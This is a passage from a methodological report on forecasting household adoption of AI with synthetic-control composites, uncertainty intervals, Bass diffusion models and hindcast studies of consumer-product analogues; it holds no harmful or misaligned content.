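The forecaster finds a range for the error in the weights and a range for the future error, then adds them. If each range has a 5% chance of being too narrow, the combined interval has at most a 10% chance of missing the true value. Suppose the composite is 0.6 internet and 0.4 personal computer, and the internet's weight is 95% certain to be between 0.4 and 0.8. At age ten the internet stood at 50% and the personal computer at 30%, so the forecast is 42%, and the uncertainty in the weights could move it to between 38% and 46%, a margin of 4 points. If the future error is 95% certain to be within 15 points, the combined margin is 19 points and the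 interval runs from 23% to 61%.

Any weighting of these two donors gives a forecast between 30% and 50%. If the interval is wider than that, the extra width has to come from the future error, for which the data provide the least evidence.

To find the range for the weights, Cattaneo and colleagues simulate random shocks like those in the matching window and work out how far such shocks could have moved the weights. Their guarantees hold only if the window is long enough. For the future error, they describe three options, all of which can use the misses from the matching window:

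- Estimate the typical size of the misses and apply a general bound on how often large ones occur.
- Assume that standardised errors keep the same distribution, and read the limits from past misses.
- Estimate the upper and lower limits directly by regression.

The general bound assumes less, so it gives wider intervals. For 95% coverage, one version uses a margin of about 2.7 standard deviations, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution with a known spread. But a standard deviation estimated from four early misses would be far too small for age ten, whichever multiplier the forecaster used.

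Cattaneo and colleagues acknowledge that all three options need strong assumptions to connect past errors with future ones. They recommend asking instead how large the future error would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Suppose a company will build a product only if at least 25% of households use AI at age ten. After subtracting 4 points for the weights, the forecast is 38%, so an overestimate of more than 13 points would spoil the plan. Three of the nine invented hindcasts missed by more than that, in either direction. Apart from the weights, this comparison needs no estimate from AI's own four years, so it is one of the more useful results a forecaster could report.

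### Uncertainty about which donors belong

The methods above take the donor pool as fixed. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls*, make membership of the composite uncertain too. Each donor has a switch $\gamma_j$, equal to 1 if the donor belongs and 0 if it doesn't, and a positive quantity $u_j$ for its relative importance. The weights are

$$w_j=\frac{u_j\gamma_j}{\sum_k u_k\gamma_k}$$

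The donor weights are never negative and sum to one, as in the standard method. The model also has a switch for each donor that includes or excludes it. It starts with prior probabilities for the switches and updates them with the target's record. Its interval then averages over many possible sets of donors. For West Germany after reunification, the 95% band had an average width of 773 dollars per person, 30% wider than the 594 from a similar model that always kept every donor.

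Lee and colleagues prove that the model will identify the right donors as the matching window grows if, among other conditions, the right set differs clearly from any set that omits one of its members. Their simulations used 40 matching periods. In the tests with 30 donors, only three of which mattered, the model selected 80% to 97% of the true donors when the donors' outcomes were independent. When common forces drove all the outcomes, it selected only 44% to 50%, although its forecasts were about as accurate as those of the model without selection. Donors that move together can replace one another without harming the forecast, as long as they keep moving together.

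With four years of AI data, this model would return an interval that mostly reflects what the forecaster had assumed about the donors before looking at AI. Early adoption curves look so alike that the data would hardly change the prior probabilities.

### Varying the analyst's choices

*Uncertainty Quantification in Synthetic Controls with Staggered Treatment Adoption* (2022) gives a general rule that an interval doesn't include uncertainty about anything treated as fixed when calculating it. Every interval here treats some of the analyst's choices as fixed. Even the Bayesian model selects only from a list of donors that someone chose.

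The uncertainty that an interval omits can be larger than the interval itself. Lee and colleagues applied five methods to the same German data and got average effects of −159, −218, −434, −1,655 and −2,427 dollars per person. These estimates span 2,268 dollars, about three times the width of the wider band. A reader might reasonably trust the two largest effects less, because they came from methods that relax the usual limits on the weights, but neither band accounts for them.

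The choice of donors can also make a conformal interval look more precise than it is. Suppose the forecaster decides that the technology with the 28-point error is not a fair comparison and removes it. If the other errors stay the same, the largest of the remaining eight is 19 points. The interval shrinks from 14–70% to 23–61%, while the stated coverage barely falls, to 8/9, or 89%. Removing the technology may be right, but the forecaster has to make that decision before seeing the errors.

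A remedy is to repeat the forecast under other defensible choices and publish all the results. To test the choice of donors, Abadie recommends removing each donor that has weight, one at a time, and refitting. When he did this for West Germany, every version still showed a loss from reunification, and the estimates centred on the original. If removing a donor changes the result a lot but leaves the early fit intact, he advises looking for an unusual event in that donor's history.

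The forecaster can add or remove attributes one at a time and also vary their weights. Abadie and Shang's exact list of possible composites in *Synthetic Control* shows how much the weights matter. For the invented fast-spreading AI, changing the weights, V, only moves nuclear weapons' share of the composite between zero and a quarter, so the forecast of the disputes index could vary only from 16 to 14.5.

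The next table shows how a forecaster might report such checks for household adoption at age ten. The alternative weights and the weekly figures are invented.

| What changes | New composite | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 internet, 0.4 personal computer | 42% |
| Donors: personal computer left out | Internet only | 50% |
| Donors: internet left out | Personal computer only | 30% |
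| Attributes: price added | 0.3 internet, 0.7 personal computer | 36% |
| Outcome: weekly use, with donors at 40% and 25% | 0.6 internet, 0.4 personal computer | 34% |

The first four rows forecast the same quantity, so the forecaster can report them together as 42%, with a 90% interval of 14% to 70% from the hindcasts and central forecasts of 30% to 50% under other donors and attributes. Weekly use is a different quantity and needs its own line and interval. Averaging it with the others would produce a number that no survey could check.

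Each alternative also needs new hindcasts, because changing the donors or attributes changes the errors. If a forecaster ran all the versions and published only the narrowest interval, that interval would no longer have its stated coverage. A fixed rule for choosing attributes avoids this problem if the forecaster reapplies it in every hindcast, because the errors then include those caused by the rule. The forecaster can't use such a rule to decide whether the question should be about any use of AI, weekly use or daily use.

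## Have composite analogues predicted past technologies?

Real hindcasts of major technologies are scarce, but market researchers have used weighted analogues to forecast sales of consumer products since the 1980s. A company has to decide how much factory capacity to build before it sells any units, so older products are often its best evidence. Some researchers have checked these forecasts against later sales.

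### The Bass model

Most of these forecasts use a growth curve that Frank Bass published in 1969. It assumes that some people, the innovators, buy a product on their own initiative, while others, the imitators, buy it because people around them already have. Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Predicting future insurance markets*, write the model as

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=(p+qF)(1-F)$$

where $F$ is the share of eventual buyers who have bought the product by time $t$. The innovation rate $p$ governs purchases that don't depend on other buyers, and the imitation rate $q$ governs how strongly past purchases encourage new ones. Multiplying $F$ by the eventual size of the market, $m$, gives the number of buyers. Yearly purchases peak at time $\ln(q/p)/(p+q)$. If $p$ is zero, the curve is logistic.

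*Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* (Albers, 2004) cites a review of published studies that found average values of 0.03 for $p$ and 0.38 for $q$. A product with those values reaches 23% of its final market after four years and 81% after ten, and its yearly sales peak soon after year six.

A few early sales figures aren't enough to estimate these numbers reliably. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) describes a Bass curve fitted to 33 quarters of data on household solar adoption. The curve's forecasts for the next five quarters were off by 47% on average, because adoption had not yet taken on an S-shape. Forecasters usually deal with this problem by borrowing $p$ and $q$ from older products and estimating $m$ separately, for example from customer surveys.

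### Weighting products by similarity

In 1985 Robert Thomas proposed a procedure for using several older products as analogues for a new one. *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) describes the procedure. The forecaster scores older products for their similarity to the new one on factors such as economic conditions, buyers' behaviour and marketing strategy, then keeps the most similar products and takes a weighted average of their $p$ and $q$ values. The weights reflect how much consumers value the attributes each older product shares with the new one.

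This is a composite analogue, but unlike a synthetic control, it takes its weights from market research or expert judgement instead of fitting them to the target's own record. It also applies them to the curves' parameters instead of the outcomes. Thomas checked his method against only two data points. Goodwin and his co-authors also object that he defined the similarity factors vaguely and that his weights require estimates of consumer preferences, which are expensive to collect and prone to bias.

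Later applications had little more data to test forecasts against. In 1993 Barry Bayus forecast sales of high-definition television by sorting older products into groups with similar sales and price patterns, then asking managers to weight the groups. He had no sales figures to check his forecast against, so he compared it with other people's. *DIRECTV*, by Bass and three colleagues, compares a 1992 forecast for a satellite television service with actual subscriptions. Managers judged that subscriptions would grow more like cable television in the 1980s than colour television in the 1960s. The forecast, which also used a survey of potential customers, proved "quite good" for 1994 to 1999. But one success with five yearly figures can't show whether the method is reliable.

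Albers points out that averaging $p$, $q$ and $m$ separately may also fail to produce a sensible curve, because the estimates for any one product depend on each other. For example, sales of a product with $p=0.03$ and $q=0.40$ peak in year 6, and sales of one with $p=0.005$ and $q=0.20$ peak in year 18. The average peak is year 12, but sales of a product with the average values of $p$ and $q$ peak in year 9. Albers therefore recommends averaging features of the curves, such as the date of peak sales.

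### A test on 21 electronic products

Goodwin and his co-authors ran a much larger test with American sales data on consumer electronics. The analogues were 23 products that went on sale before 1995, such as camcorders, fax machines and black-and-white televisions. The targets were 21 later products, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. The researchers estimated $p$ and $q$ for the analogues from sales up to 1995 alone, then used those values to forecast 210 yearly sales figures for the targets.

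The 13 attributes used to measure similarity included portability, usefulness to small businesses, and how many days an average earner would have to work to buy the product. Error is the average miss as a percentage of the product's average yearly sales, so an error of 50% means that forecasts for a product averaging a million sales a year typically missed by 500,000.

| Source of p and q | Average error |
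|---|---|
| The target's own full sales record | 14% |
| The best single analogue, chosen with hindsight | 30% |
| The five most similar analogues, weighted equally | 53% |
| All 23 analogues, weighted equally | 53% |
| Regression on the attributes | 54% |
| The three most similar, with half the weight on the closest | 59% |
| The single most similar analogue | 65% |
| One analogue chosen at random | 69% |
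| Published averages for consumer electronics (two sources) | 69% and 103% |

Combining several analogues predicted better than using one. For smartphones, the forecast from a blend of the three most similar products was off by 29%, while the forecast from the best single analogue was off by 45%. But the most similar product was not significantly better than a random one, and there was no strong evidence that three or five similar products beat the same number of random ones. Most of the improvement from averaging randomly chosen analogues came from the first five or six.

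These results support averaging but give little support to elaborate weights. One possible explanation is that the similarity score counted all 13 attributes, including irrelevant ones that obscured the useful ones. The regression kept only the attributes that helped explain past sales, but did no better than a plain average of all 23 products.

The analogues also led to forecasts of adoption that were too slow. Imitation rates were higher among the newer products, and the regression underestimated $q$ by 0.26 on average. With the typical values above, raising $q$ by that much shifts peak sales from year 6.2 to year 4.6. Part of the apparent increase in $q$ may be a statistical artefact, because short sales records tend to inflate estimates of it. A forecaster of AI who relies on old donors risks the same error and can't know its size in advance.

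The test was easier than a real forecast because Goodwin and his co-authors took each target's market size from its actual sales, which nobody would have known at launch. They also excluded analogues with fewer than five years of sales, so short-lived products couldn't contribute. The errors of around 50% are therefore probably lower than a real forecast would produce, although they are close to the 49% that a 1967 study found for companies' own forecasts of new consumer products.

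### Adding the target's early record

AI already has four years of data, so tests that use a product's early record are more relevant. Bayesian versions of the Bass model start with a range of likely values for $p$, $q$ and $m$, taken from similar products, and narrow it as sales figures arrive. Ramírez-Hassan and Montoya-Blandón (2020), in *Forecasting from others' experience*, found that this approach beat competing methods when there was little or no sales history. Their three real cases, room air conditioners, BlackBerry devices and compressed natural gas, are too few to establish how often it would work. Maier and Scherer add random variation around the curve to produce many possible paths for electric cars in Germany, which is unusual in this field. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series for new durable products*,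 note that published forecasts seldom include even an interval.

Sood, James and Tellis (2009), in *Functional Regression*, developed a method that doesn't assume a Bass curve. It describes each product's early adoption as the average curve plus a few standard deviations from it:

$$X_i(t)\approx\mu(t)+e_{i1}\varphi_1(t)+e_{i2}\varphi_2(t)$$

Here $\mu(t)$ is the average curve and the $\varphi$ terms are the most common ways curves differ from it. The first pattern separates high adoption from low, and the second separates early growth from late. The scores $e_{i1}$ and $e_{i2}$ measure how strongly product $i$ shows each pattern. A regression then relates these scores, and similar ones for the speed of growth, to what happened later.

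The working paper behind the article, *Functional Data Analysis* (2007), reports tests on 760 adoption curves for 21 household products in 70 countries. The researchers divided the curves at random into ten groups and forecast each group from the other nine. Each forecast used a product's first five years to predict yearly growth in the share of households that had it. The table shows the average error.

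| Method | Error in year 6 (percentage points) | Error in year 10 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other curves | 0.91 | 1.96 |
| Bass curve fitted to the target's own record | 0.30 | 1.95 |
| Functional regression | 0.24 | 1.58 |
| Functional regression, told which product it is | 0.25 | 0.99 |

A Bass curve fitted to five years of a product's own data predicted the next year well. By year ten it was no better than the average of all the other curves, which ignores the target's record. Combining the product's own record with the other curves reduced the year-ten error by about a fifth. Identifying the product halved the error, since the method could forecast DVD players in Spain from DVD players in France, but a new technology can't benefit from that. Even the version without product labels learned from such curves, because the random groups separated countries, not products.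 Generative AI reached most countries at about the same time, so no country has a record of its second decade.

The sample also left out products that had not yet reached their fastest growth, which again excluded many failures. The results therefore show that pooling curves helps predict the growth of successful products, but not that it works for a product unlike any in the pool.

Simple averages did well in another test. In *Forecasting New Product Trial with Analogous Series*, Wright and Stern (2015) forecast how many people would try a new grocery product or how many doctors would prescribe a new drug within a year. They calculated the average share of the year-end total that other products had reached by week 13, then divided the new product's week-13 figure by that share. For example, if other products had reached 40% of their year-end total by week 13 and 2% of households had tried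 the new one, the year-end forecast would be 5%.

Forecasts of 12 national launches, each based on the other 11, had an average error of 13%. Three standard models fitted to the same 13 weeks had errors of 27% to 30%. On 34 further drug launches, the analogue forecasts had an error 43% lower than the best fitted model's. The analogues were weighted equally, so these results are evidence for combining a plain average with the target's own level.

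*RAID* (2026) explains why the forecast's level should come from the target where possible. Two versions of Amazon's Echo Dot speaker had nearly identical descriptions, but their weekly sales differed by a factor of 112. The method therefore puts the analogues on a common scale before averaging their paths.

Scaling up the analogues works less well when adoption is near its ceiling. Internet use among American adults doubled when the technology was between three and a half and seven years old, but doubling AI's 62% gives an impossible 124%. None of the products in Wright and Stern's study approached saturation within the forecast year.

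### Predicting from attributes

Researchers have also tried to learn which attributes predict a product's curve, much as a forecaster would choose attributes for a synthetic control. Albers describes a study of 20 consumer products and telecommunications services in which price changes, time savings, technical risk and similar attributes explained 85% of the variation, but the model's predictions on data held back from the fit were unsatisfactory. *Pre-launch new product demand forecasting using the Bass model* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2014) used six statistical and machine-learning methods to predict two Bass parameters from product attributes. Most of the six beat the conventional analogy method, and a combination of them did better still.

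The closest recent test is by Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*. In 2022 they asked 678 American adults about ownership of 65 consumer technologies and had them rate the technologies on usefulness, enjoyment, ease of use and social influence. In 2025 they asked a similar sample about ownership again. They removed one technology at a time, fitted a model to the other 64, and predicted how many respondents' households owned the missing one.

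A baseline that used only the technology's age missed by 14.4 percentage points on average. Adding people's ratings reduced this to 12.0 points. With ratings from two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the errors were 7.5 and 7.1 points. But the AI models gave their ratings in 2026, when they could already have learned which products had succeeded. People rating familiar products in 2022 had some of the same advantage.

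The attributes also failed to predict how ownership changed between 2022 and 2025. The model did no better than assuming no change. A composite for AI has to predict change, so the improvement in predicted levels is only limited encouragement. Vartanova and colleagues have published predictions of 2027 ownership for eleven products from 2025 and 2026, which will provide a test without hindsight.

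### Structured analogies

Some questions about AI, such as whether governments will agree to restrict it, have categories as answers. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested a procedure for such questions. Experts read disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a confrontation between two countries over water. For each conflict, they listed similar cases, rated each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and chose the outcome of the conflict that would best match what had happened in that case. The forecast was the outcome matched to the most similar case.

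These forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts who used their own judgement and 28% for chance. Accuracy was 60% for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, although this figure comes from only 23 forecasts.

Blending analogies did not improve forecasts of conflicts. In a draft of the study, Green and Armstrong (2004) tried four ways of using all 210 analogies, three of them weighted by similarity. Each was right only 39% or 40% of the time. This differs from the electronics results, perhaps because averaging cancels random errors in numbers such as $p$ and $q$, whereas a weaker analogy for a conflict adds support for a wrong outcome. This is another reason to keep government control of AI out of any blend.

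The draft also contains some evidence for fixed rules. In 22 cases, experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, and those forecasts were right 25% of the time. Applying the rule to the same analogies would have produced the right forecast 45% of the time.

### From consumer products to general-purpose technologies

The consumer results probably overstate how well a composite would forecast AI. A camcorder did much the same job in its tenth year as in its first, whereas AI systems gain new uses as they spread. A manufacturer can also estimate the market size for a DVD player from how many households might want one, but how much AI will eventually be used is a main point of disagreement. The electronics forecasts were given the market size and still missed by half.

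Forecasters of AI also have fewer analogues to use, between six and 13 technologies, with much less consistent records. Goodwin and his co-authors had 23 analogues from one industry, with sales recorded by one organisation. Few of these tests run beyond about ten years, whereas electricity took several decades to change factories.

Goodwin and his co-authors examined 54 products from five groups, including farm equipment, medical equipment and production technology. After allowing for launch date, market size and length of record, they found no significant difference between the groups in $p$ or $q$. The advantage of averaging several analogues may therefore extend beyond electronics. But the finding is discouraging for anyone choosing donors by category, because products within a group differed about as much as products from different groups.

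### A hindcast that would test the idea

A direct test would run the leave-one-out hindcasts used to build the conformal interval on real technologies. The forecaster would treat each major technology in turn as if it were AI today, hide everything that happened to it after its fourth year, and use a synthetic control to forecast its adoption at ages 10 and 15. Before making any forecasts, the forecaster would publish the list of technologies, the rule for launch dates, the measure of adoption, the attributes and their weights.

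The forecaster would make three other forecasts from the same information, using equal weights on all donors, the single nearest analogue, and a logistic curve fitted to the target's own four years. The logistic curve is likely to be the weakest, because fitting it means estimating a ceiling, a steepness and a midpoint from only four data points. A second version with the ceiling fixed at 100% of households would be a fairer comparison.

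The donors' records also need a cut-off. When the IBM PC turned four in 1985, no forecaster could have used the internet's later growth. A strict test would use only what was known in the year the target turned four, as Goodwin and his co-authors did with their 1995 limit. This leaves the earliest technologies with no donors. Allowing later technologies as donors would give more hindcasts, but these hindcasts would test whether technologies resemble one another rather than whether anyone could have made the forecast at the time.

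The survey figures on computers and the internet allow one crude test. In 1999, when the internet was four years old, about a third of American adults used it. With the computer as the only donor, a synthetic control, equal weights and the nearest analogue all give the same forecast for age seven, in 2002: just under 30%. Scaling the computer's growth to the internet's own level, as Wright and Stern did for groceries, gives about 43%. The actual figure was 60%. Both forecasts were too low because the older donor had grown more slowly, as with the electronics.

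A full test would be convincing only if the synthetic control beat equal weights by a clear margin. If the two methods were equally good, the synthetic control would still have the smaller error for at least 10 of 13 independent technologies about 5% of the time. With only six technologies, it would need to have the smaller error for all six to bring the probability of a chance result below 5%.

Nobody appears to have published this test. The nearest studies each cover part of it:

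| Study | Holds out the whole product or technology | Uses its early record | Forecasts its later path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwin and co-authors | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sood and colleagues | No, other countries remain | Yes | Yes |
| Wright and Stern | Yes | Yes, in weeks | Yes, to the end of year one |
| Vartanova and colleagues | Yes | No | No, only the level of ownership |

Unlike a synthetic control, none of the four fits donor weights to the target's early record. The calculation would be easy, but it would be harder to assemble comparable figures for each technology's first four years.
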